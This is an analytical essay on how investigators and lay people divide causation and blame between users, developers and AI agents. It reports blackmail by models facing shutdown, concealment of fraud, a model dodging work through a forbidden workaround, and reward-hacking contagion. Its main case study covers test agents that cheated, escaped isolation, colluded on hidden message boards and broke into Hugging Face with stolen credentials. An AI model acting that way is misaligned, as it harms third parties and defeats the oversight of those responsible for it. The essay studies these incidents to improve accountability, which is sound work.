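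What a model knew can also differ from what it could have known. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a founder close a company. The files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder's own account. At his request, the model replaced that line with a generic one, and its reasoning never mentioned concealing fraud. In a neighbouring run, it recognised that the figure given to investors was misleading and refused to send it. The second run shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the first run.

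### Blackmail and one line of a prompt

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the system down that afternoon. It then tried to blackmail him, which looks like self-preservation.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Hopman and colleagues, who removed one instruction from the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 then fell from 86% of runs to 18%.

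Of every 100 runs with the instruction, 86 ended in blackmail, compared with 18 of every 100 without it. Even if those 18 would also have ended in blackmail with the instruction, the other 68 of the 86, or 79%, depended on it. The instruction was therefore a but-for cause of most of the blackmail, so the causal model should include whoever wrote the prompt.

The experiment does not show that the model was confused. The instruction did not ask for blackmail, and a prompt can lead a model to do something it recognises as wrong, just as a suggestion can lead a person to do so. The experiment also does not explain the remaining 18%.

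Macar and colleagues, in *Thought Branches* (2025), studied the motive differently, by taking transcripts of blackmail by four other models and regenerating the text from each sentence of the reasoning 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often blackmail followed. This is evidence that those sentences didn't cause the blackmail, but a self-preservation motive could have influenced the models in some other way, and the result may not apply to Claude.

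### Kimi K2 Thinking and the shortcut

In one case study from *Model Incrimination*, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a file (save it to the project's official record). The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could fix all the errors or use a workaround that violated its instructions, and it chose a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

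The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort. It used the workaround steadily less often as the number of errors to fix fell, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the case in the third person, it never said that the errors should stay, which it should sometimes have said if it had misunderstood the task. These results are good evidence that the model is disposed to avoid work.

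They then looked for signs that the model knew it was defying the user. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model that knew would choose to show less more often after cheating. The model showed no such pattern. The researchers concluded that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover anything up.

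The last possibility deserves more weight than the others because a model that knowingly disobeys is misaligned under the definition even if it doesn't hide the evidence. The model also wrote statements such as "My approach is more proper than the user's", which suggests some awareness that the user wanted something else. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a wide sense that includes reasons that lie in the system's own training, so a disposition to avoid work could count as misalignment even without such awareness.

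### Causes in training

These experiments explain an action by the situation and the model's dispositions. They do not explain where the dispositions came from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants developers to investigate that too, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its questions about the incident itself include:

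- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop, and did it try to deceive anyone?
- Did separate copies of the model collude?
- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

Its questions about root causes include:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
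- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably address the causes?

METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them in depth. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation took six days on site, and Redwood Research notes that earlier incidents from training were outside its scope.

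The answers are relevant to the developer's state of mind as well as the model's. If an agent had often paid false invoices during training, the developer should have known about this tendency, whether or not its staff noticed it.

### A procedure for reaching a label

An investigator can combine causes, norms and states of mind as follows:

1. List each actor's relevant conduct, with a separate entry for each act or omission.
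2. Record its causal status: a cause, part of a joint cause, preempted, or not a cause.
3. Record any norm it broke and where that norm comes from.
4. Record the actor's state of mind as intended, knew, should have known, did not know, or unresolved, and give the evidence.
5. Apply every label whose conditions the entries meet.
6. Name a primary label only if the form requires one, using a rule fixed before the investigation.

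The table applies this to three variants of the payment incident. All six variables equal 1 in each variant, and causal status follows Halpern's 2015 definition. In the second and third variants, a swindler has fooled the employee.

| Conduct | Causal status | Variant 1: a thief asks | Variant 2: the agent recognises the fraud | Variant 3: nobody recognises the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Part of a joint cause | Broke the law; intended the theft | No breach; did not know | No breach; did not know |
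| Developer's training | Part of a joint cause | No testing rule broken; knowledge unresolved | Same | Same |
| Developer's filter | Cause | Missed a payment it was meant to stop | Same | No breach: built only for payments over $50,000 |
| Company's review | Cause | Reviewer skipped a required check | Same | No breach: nobody had the job |
| Agent's payment | Cause | Against the developer's wishes; knowledge unresolved | Against the developer's wishes; knew | Against the developer's wishes; did not know |
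| **Labels** | | Misuse and oversight failure; misalignment or mistake unresolved | Misalignment and oversight failure | Mistake |

The swindler meant harm but was not a user and gave the agent no instructions, so the investigator should record the fraud separately. For the third variant, the investigator should also note that the company gave an agent access to its bank account without assigning a reviewer.

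A rule that ranks intended harm first, then knowing harm, then breaches of duty would make the primary labels misuse, misalignment and mistake. A rule that picks the breach that a single fix would have corrected in time to prevent the loss could make "oversight failure" primary in the first two variants. Either rule is defensible, but a company that chooses between them after an incident can pick whichever embarrasses it less.

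The entry should stay unresolved rather than default to "mistake" or "misalignment". Assuming a mistake would benefit a capable misaligned model, which is likely to act where it can plausibly seem confused. Many cases do have innocent explanations, though, and assuming misalignment would mislabel them. Meanwhile, the company can adopt a safeguard that works in either case, such as having a person release each payment through a system the agent cannot alter.

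## A full example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody has found evidence that a person told them to. Unlike the payment incident, which had a separate user, developer and deployer, this one had OpenAI in all three roles and involved hundreds of agents. The investigator therefore has to separate the agents' conduct from the company's, and the company's decisions from one another.

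### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. METR estimates that about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Nearly all the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

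In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

- **May.** Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. Late in the month, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- **26–27 June.** Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and its improvised message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop.
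- **4–6 July.** The agents' traffic crashed the service. Security staff discovered the intrusion, closed the route they had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages.
- **7 July.** OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July.** Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **10–13 July.** Agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. They used these, along with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own code on 41 of its servers and copy private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.
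- **16–21 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI received an alert about other activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and announced its role on 21 July.

People at OpenAI therefore had several chances to prevent the break-in: when the team noticed the notes in May, when staff handled the June alert, when the company approved the restart, and while the new tests were running.

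### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six resemble the questions about agents' conduct and reasoning that METR wants asked after any such incident. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well the company responded. METR also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so it could not re-run the episode under changed conditions.

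These terms limited which causes the investigators could identify. They could find that a test built by others had contributed, but they had to treat OpenAI's training and safeguards as background conditions. OpenAI discusses both at length in its own report, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. But METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. Two investigations therefore provide evidence about the agents' conduct, but most of the evidence about training, monitoring and response comes from OpenAI, the company under investigation.

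### Hundreds of agents, one break-in

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. The break-in would still have happened if any one ordinary participant had stayed out, so none of them was individually a but-for cause.

A simple causal model needs four variables:

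- **G**: enough agents joined the attack for it to succeed.
- **D**: nobody at OpenAI stopped the runs in time.
- **W**: Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses that the agents could use.
- **H**: the agents broke in.

H = min(G, D, W)

G is 1 if at least *m* agents joined, but nobody knows *m*. If 50 agents would have been enough, 650 of the 700 would have had to stay out before the break-in depended on each of the remaining 50. Each participant then has a degree of responsibility of 1/651 and is part of a joint cause under Halpern's 2015 definition.

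A few agents did more than the rest. One found the exposed credentials and later the first way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another was the first to run commands there. Their acts may not have been but-for causes, because other agents might soon have done the same things. On 9 July, two agents independently escaped the same layer of isolation. Other agents had also set up a message board about five hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about it. Such parallel discoveries suggest that the first agent to find a route often preempted another that would have found it later. Many agents also reproduced the first technique that worked against Hugging Face, but this is weaker evidence because they had read about it on the main board.

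METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If one warning would have led OpenAI to stop the runs, then every agent's silence was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/651 for an attacker's participation. This includes the silence of an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. It would be absurd to conclude that this agent was 651 times as much at fault as an attacker. An omission matters for a label only if someone had a duty to act, and it is not clear that the agents had a duty to report or a way to do so.

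### The decisions above the agents

The agents were copies of two models taking the same test, so a single decision by OpenAI could affect all of them at once. The break-in could therefore be overdetermined at the level of agents and still depend on particular decisions. The answers in the table depend on the alternative chosen for comparison.

| Candidate cause | Alternative | Did the break-in depend on it? |
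|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable test tasks | Every task has a solution | Probably |
| Training that rewarded cheating | OpenAI detects the cheating and withholds the reward | Unresolved |
| Persistence | Agents stop at the limits used in OpenAI's products | Probably |
| Messages between agents | Each agent works in isolation | Probably, for an attack of this size |
| Safeguards left off | The test uses OpenAI's production instructions and a reviewer for risky actions | Probably |
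| Decision of 27 June | Staff stop that run | Probably not |
| Decision of 27 June | Staff also make sure that those in charge understand the message board | Possibly |
| Restart on 7 July | No tests that week | Yes |
| No timely alert in July | Staff receive an alert before the break-in | Only if they would have stopped the runs |
| Weaknesses at third parties | None that the agents could use | Yes |

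The restart is the clearest case. The attacking agents came from tests that began on or after 7 July, so they would not have been running without those tests. But if OpenAI had waited a week and then restarted under the same conditions, a similar break-in would probably have happened a week later. The most useful alternative for an investigator to consider is a restart after OpenAI had properly isolated the agents.

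The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks worse than the restart, since someone had seen the problem, but stopping the run might have changed little. The rebuild in July erased the run's messages anyway, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a different flaw to reach the internet. Stopping the run might even have prevented the crash that led OpenAI to make repairs. The failure to pass on information probably mattered more. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or its significance, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. If those leaders had known, they might have delayed the restart.

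The missing alert in July raises the same problem as the broken alarm and the inattentive operator. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But in June the staff received an alert, correctly identified the activity and let the run continue. If they would have done the same in July, neither the missing alert nor the lenient response was a but-for cause, but the two were jointly a cause. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which addresses the lenient response.

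The evidence on unsolvable tasks is strong but indirect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Difficulty and persistence are hard to separate, because an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to keep working. An experiment could separate them by giving similar agents the same budgets but only solvable tasks.

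OpenAI found cases in which an agent cheated during training and was rewarded for it. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original and copied it. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. These findings make it plausible that training strengthened the disposition to behave this way, but they do not show that a model trained without those rewards would have stayed out of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, but an investigator cannot tell which model was more inclined to join without knowing how many Sol agents OpenAI launched.

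The break-in would not have happened if Hugging Face had had none of these weaknesses. But the agents found several, so repairing one might not have been enough to stop them. Because unknown flaws are common in software, a normality ordering would rank them as lesser causes than the agents' conduct.

### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.

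These experiments are better evidence than a transcript because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the result. But they show only what can happen to "a model", which may not be the one that led the attack. METR reports that even OpenAI's researchers no longer have access to that one.

The finding is also about the rate of attacks, while the investigator wants to know about one break-in. Suppose the drop had applied in full and reduced the expected number of attackers from 700 to 7. If each agent decided independently, the chance of no attackers would be about one in 1,100. The production setup would then have prevented the break-in only if seven agents were too few to carry it out. METR believes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, which supports the idea that seven were too few. But one agent made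 the first breakthrough against Hugging Face, so a smaller intrusion might have happened anyway.

OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect, on recorded runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But because the runs were recorded, this test cannot show what a persistent agent would have tried after the reviewer blocked it.

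OpenAI also claims that the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This is true but less useful, because those filters would have flagged ordinary ExploitGym answers too. OpenAI had a reason to turn the filters off for a test of hacking ability, but that did not require leaving the agents unwatched.

### Whether the agents learned it from each other

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI agents copy one another's misconduct. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents,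 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid controlled what many of the agents saw, so the experiments show that a bad example can cause cheating. This finding of general causation makes copying a plausible explanation for what happened in July, but it does not show that copying caused the attack on Hugging Face. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and tested only released models, which did not include the model that led the attack.

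The attack resembles the experiments. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. But that discovery gave every agent a working method as well as an example to follow. The agents also shared a goal, and most were copies of the same model, so many might have used the method regardless of what the others did. One agent did cite its peers as a reason: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." To find out how much the example mattered, an investigator would have to re-run the agents with the same technical information but no sign that others were using it.

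Vaid also found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). OpenAI's rebuild had erased the old messages and the tests of 7 July used fresh agents, so the old board's example cannot have influenced those agents directly. Yet a new board appeared within about a day. A disposition acquired in training is a better explanation, especially as OpenAI says it had trained the main model while agents were using the earlier board.

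Not every model copies other agents' cheating. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Objections from other agents can also reduce cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one honest warning and 2 after two. In a similar case that METR found in July, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, then dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation. The agents' training and the messages they exchanged probably combined to influence what they did, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

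### The published labels

OpenAI's description of the event changed over the summer. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described it as an "unprecedented cyber incident" in which the models were trying to get the test's solutions. That description emphasises the flaws and stolen credentials, and the relevant norm is that computer systems should keep intruders out. By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) listed four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. These all concern the agents' conduct, and the relevant norm is that an agent should stay within its task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

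Journalists and analysts placed more responsibility on the people in charge. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company did not know about the break-in for a week. This treats the incident as a safeguard failure, based on the norm that developers should monitor powerful agents while they run. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) uses that label because warning signs were missed, based on the norm that staff should recognise such signs and act on them.

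These labels are compatible, but some of the facts used to support them did not contribute to the break-in. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, so OpenAI's failure to notice anything between then and 19 July cannot have caused the break-in. That failure is relevant to a separate harm, because the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems during those days. An investigator who calls the break-in an "incident-response failure" should base that label on what staff did in May, June and early July.

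OpenAI also calls the event an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. It leaves out its decisions to run the test without production safeguards and to restart it. "Rare" is also doubtful, because in May an agent in training had already used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a missing file. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. The combination of events may explain the scale of the agents' attack in July better than why they used other people's accounts.

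### Which labels fit

The procedure for reaching a label gives these entries for the main conduct:

| Conduct | Causal status | Norm | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents joined the attack | Mostly parts of a joint cause | Their instructions confined them to the test target | Many knew it was out of scope |
| OpenAI rewarded cheating in training | Unresolved | Rewards should go to intended solutions | Unresolved |
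| OpenAI restarted the tests | Cause | The agents were supposed to be isolated | Leaders did not know about the message board, but other staff did |
| OpenAI failed to stop the July runs | Cause, or jointly a cause with the missing alert | Monitoring was supposed to detect dangerous activity | Should have known, given the earlier alerts |
| Hugging Face's software had flaws | Jointly a cause | No breach shown | Did not know about the flaws |

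**Misalignment** has strong support as a cause. METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was allowed. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for this in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. But it noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which would make them look better. Some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate. That might excuse an agent that believed it had permission, but it would not excuse the agent that wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

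The agents broke in for a different reason than the one OpenAI first announced. They had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours, but they expected the scoring software to also check how they had obtained them. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Most of the attackers were therefore breaking in to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They were mistaken about the scoring, not about whether they had permission to enter Hugging Face's systems.

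**Oversight failure** also has strong support, much of it from OpenAI's admissions. The isolation failed, the monitoring missed the attack, and the people who recognised the earlier warning signs did not get the tests stopped. It is less clear that any individual broke a rule. OpenAI is still developing criteria for which agent behaviour staff must escalate, so those on call in June may have had no clear standard to follow, though the company can still be responsible for failing to give them one.

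The evidence rules out the label **mistake** for the agents that knew they were out of scope. It also rules out **structural risk**, as Shah and colleagues define it, because one company could have prevented the harm by changing its own controls, even though no single agent could have prevented it by staying out.

**Misuse** does not fit either, because nobody has found a person who used the agents to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff asked the agents to attack practice targets, which was the purpose of the test. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions, but METR, which had the transcripts, reports that the agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail the test. A sentence in the full instructions could still have encouraged the agents to go too far, as one line did in the blackmail experiment. Whoever wrote it would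 then have contributed to the break-in, but would not be a misuser unless they intended harm.

The main open question is whether the agents would have broken in if OpenAI had not rewarded cheating in training. To answer it, investigators would need the locked model, the training records and, ideally, a version of the model trained without those rewards, which they could give the same test in a properly isolated environment. The records would also show how often OpenAI had rewarded such behaviour before July, and so whether the company should have expected it. So far OpenAI has published graphs and a few examples from the training.

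## How people divide causation between user, developer and AI

Most people who assign causes to AI incidents do so without equations, as did the journalists and analysts who labelled the Hugging Face break-in. Jurors decide whether a company's conduct led to an injury, investigators choose which finding to put first, and annotators fill in a "main cause" field after reading a news report. Carro and Lagnado point out that even legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. They ran five experiments to find out how people judge harms involving AI, and took no position on how people should judge them.

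### One bank hack, five experiments

Carro and Lagnado recruited 50 people for the first experiment and about 160 for each of the others. Every participant read about a hack of hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, which cost the bank and its clients millions of dollars. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution, so a low score means they thought the contribution was necessary.

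The table gives the average causal ratings:

| Experiment | Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User sets an innocent goal; AI chooses to hack | 42 | 80 | – |
| 2 | User orders the hack | 82 | 62 | – |
| 2 | User sets the goal; AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| 2 | AI sets the goal and chooses to hack | 48 | 78 | – |
| 3 | AI orders the hack; user carries it out | 84 | 56 | – |
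| 3 | AI sets the goal; user chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | – |
| 4 | User orders the hack; developer had ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| 4 | User sets the goal; AI chooses to hack; developer had tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| 5 | User orders the hack; AI has two parts | 89 | Language model 52, acting tool 57 | – |
| 5 | User sets the goal; AI with two parts chooses to hack | 25 | Language model 69, acting tool 78 | – |

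In the first experiment, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack a bank. Participants rated the AI well above the user on the first three scales. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy. When Brown ordered the hack himself, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him (23) and without the AI (21).

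In the most autonomous version, Brown only tells the AI that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI decides that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank. Neither rating differed significantly from the version in which Brown asked for money. Brown's causal rating of 48 seems high for a man who requested nothing, but other researchers have found similar reactions. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) found fault with the user in every scenario, often for not understanding the AI's limits, and some held the developer responsible for anything the technology did.

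Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI in their third experiment. Participants gave a human who ordered the hack a causal rating of 82, but an AI that ordered it only 56. They rated a human who carried out such an order 84 and an AI that did so 62. When the human or AI was given only a goal and chose to hack, they rated the human 93 and the AI 80. Their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the act did not differ significantly between the human and the AI in any of these comparisons.

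The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and the user, Brown, went grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of about 80 in both versions.

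In the fifth experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model. In earlier research on chains of two people, participants also assigned more causation to whoever acted last. Brown's rating was 25, half his rating for the same request in the second experiment.

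Splitting the AI into two parts also lowered its own rating, from 79.5 to an average of 73.5 across them. Carro and Lagnado report a larger fall, to 68.7, but that is the language model's rating alone.

### Did the developer displace the user?

Carro and Lagnado conclude that when Brown had set only a goal, adding the developer to the story reduced his causal rating from 51 to 38. Nothing in a causal model explains this drop, because the losses still depend on Brown's request, which has a degree of responsibility of 1 with or without the developer.

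But the evidence for the fall is weak. The rating of 51 comes from the second experiment, in which Brown also said he wanted the money for a political campaign. The first and fourth experiments left out that detail. Participants in the first gave Brown 42, and chance could easily explain the gap between 42 and 38. Brown's shopping trip may have raised his rating and hidden a real effect, but these experiments cannot show that. The evidence that splitting the AI has an effect is stronger, because 25 is well below both 51 and 42.

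With the developer present, the AI's rating fell from 80 to 73. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between this fall and the fall in the other human's rating, although they also say that the developer's presence affected only the other human's rating.

When Brown ordered the hack, including a developer in the story clearly did raise participants' rating of how likely the losses would have been without him, from 23 to 59. They may have assumed that once a company had released such a dangerous AI, somebody else would have used it to rob the bank. They still gave Brown a causal rating of 86. This agrees with the usual view of preemption, that the actual culprit is no less a cause because someone else was ready to do the same thing.

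### When another party breaks a norm

Better-controlled experiments show that one party's wrongdoing can make people rate another party as less of a cause. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with an American case from 1870, *Carter v. Towne*. A man sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it. The child was injured, and the court held that the seller was not the cause because the women had been negligent.

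Kominsky and colleagues kept one party's innocent act the same and varied whether a second party broke a norm. In one story, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends while Bill either buys or steals the right half. In another, Suzy and Billy use a computer at the same moment, which deletes some emails, and in some versions Billy is not allowed to. The last story replaces wrongdoing with luck. A player wins through a coin toss and a roll of the dice, and the roll needed is either likely or very unlikely. Participants rated the innocent act, or the coin toss, from 1 to 7:

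| Story | What the outcome needed | Other factor normal | Other factor abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends | Both | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Computer | Both | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector | Both | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Motion detector | Either | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin and dice | Both | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin and dice | Either | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Kominsky and colleagues explain this by saying that people ask whether an act would have been enough to cause the outcome if the other party had behaved normally. When both acts were needed, Suzy's would not have been enough. Icard and colleagues' formula uses the same idea of sufficiency.

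A wish to excuse innocent people cannot easily explain this pattern. Suzy's rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90 even when the deleted emails contained viruses and the outcome was good. The pattern also appeared with a coin, which people have no reason to excuse.

The results conflict with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. When Billy broke the rule, participants rated Suzy 2.46 if both acts were needed and 4.53 if either was enough. Her degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, which is the opposite order.

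In the bank case, this account predicts that a negligent developer will lower Brown's rating but not the AI's. Brown's request might not have led to a hack if the developer had tested properly, whereas the AI's decision to hack, once made, is enough to cause one. The account also seems to predict a lower rating for Brown when he orders the hack and the developer has ignored its tests, but his rating rose from 82 to 86. Kominsky and colleagues tested only innocent parties, so a second party's wrongdoing may do little to lower the rating of someone who has also done wrong.

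### People and machines that share control

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars that a person and a machine drive together. In the main scenario, neither swerves and a pedestrian dies. Either could have prevented the death, so each failure is a but-for cause. In each of the first two experiments, participants still rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale combining blame and causation. A machine that was the main driver received 57 with a human backup and 68 with another machine as backup. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

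*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found that participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less able does not explain why they excused it.

The gap shrank in more realistic conditions. It was about 11 points when participants read mock newspaper articles, and less than 3 points when Awad and Levine showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. They warn that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers when both drivers err, and suggest setting safety standards by federal law instead. Such a small gap gives that warning limited support. The Florida jury also held Tesla liable along with the driver, although one verdict is weak evidence.

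People show a similar preference for blaming humans when a human and an AI work as a team. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked roughly 1,800 people to consider a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants. The stories did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated a human as 7 to 14 points more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that human. The belief that AI has less autonomy helped explain the effect, but beliefs about whether it has a mind did not.

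Together, these three sets of results show that when one party is clearly at fault, people name that party, whether human or AI. When both are at fault, or nobody knows who is, people tend to name the human. But this pattern does not hold everywhere. Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the machine, and a healthcare study that found little difference.

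Blaming operators can hurt people who had little control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for operators who absorb the blame when a larger system fails, and gives Chernobyl as an example. Operators in that position may feel less responsible themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose how to respond to emergencies while an AI blocked some of the six possible actions. Participants left with only one action felt less responsible, and less of a cause, than those with two, four or six, but they did not rate the developer as more responsible.

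Faas and colleagues designed the last emergency to end in a crash whatever the participants did. Even so, participants who could choose among actions felt more responsible than those who could not. Their ratings seem to have followed how much control they thought they had.

### Errors, norms or missing facts

Carro and Lagnado's ratings differ from the formal accounts in several ways, which probably have different explanations.

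People seem to make an error when they rate Brown as less of a cause because the story describes the AI's parts. His rating halves, even though he makes the same request and the AI commits the same crime. Halpern and Hitchcock expect that adding a step along an existing causal path will not change which events count as causes. The extra detail may make Brown seem further from the crime, but his distance from it is the same in both versions. A user's lawyer could exploit this effect by describing the AI's components at length.

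**The role swap looks like a judgement about norms.** Participants rated a human's act as more causal than the same act by an AI, but not as more necessary. They may have felt that laws against theft are meant for people, and that a person given a criminal order should refuse it. The blame ratings support this, because they differed even more. For carrying out the order to hack, the human received 87 and the AI 47. A normality ordering can represent such a judgement by treating the human's crime as the greater departure from the norm. An investigator should record the judgement as a finding about norms, because it adds no information about causes.

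Carro and Lagnado favour a rival explanation, that people see an AI following orders as a mechanism that passes on someone else's decision. This explains the difference well when the AI is following an order, but less well when the AI chooses the crime itself, because the story then describes its choice in the same terms as the human's.

**The difference between ordering a crime and setting a goal suggests that the basic models omit how reliably a request leads to harm.** Brown's request is a but-for cause in both stories, but an order to hack a bank will lead an obedient AI to do so in most circumstances, while a request for money usually will not. A model of one incident shows only whether the harm depended on the request. Reliability helps distinguish a user who used the AI as a tool from one whom the AI surprised, and investigators can estimate it by re-running the system. But people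 must also respond to something else, because Brown's rating barely changed when he made a remark about his campaign instead of requesting money, although the remark was a much less reliable way to cause a hack.

### From ratings to decisions

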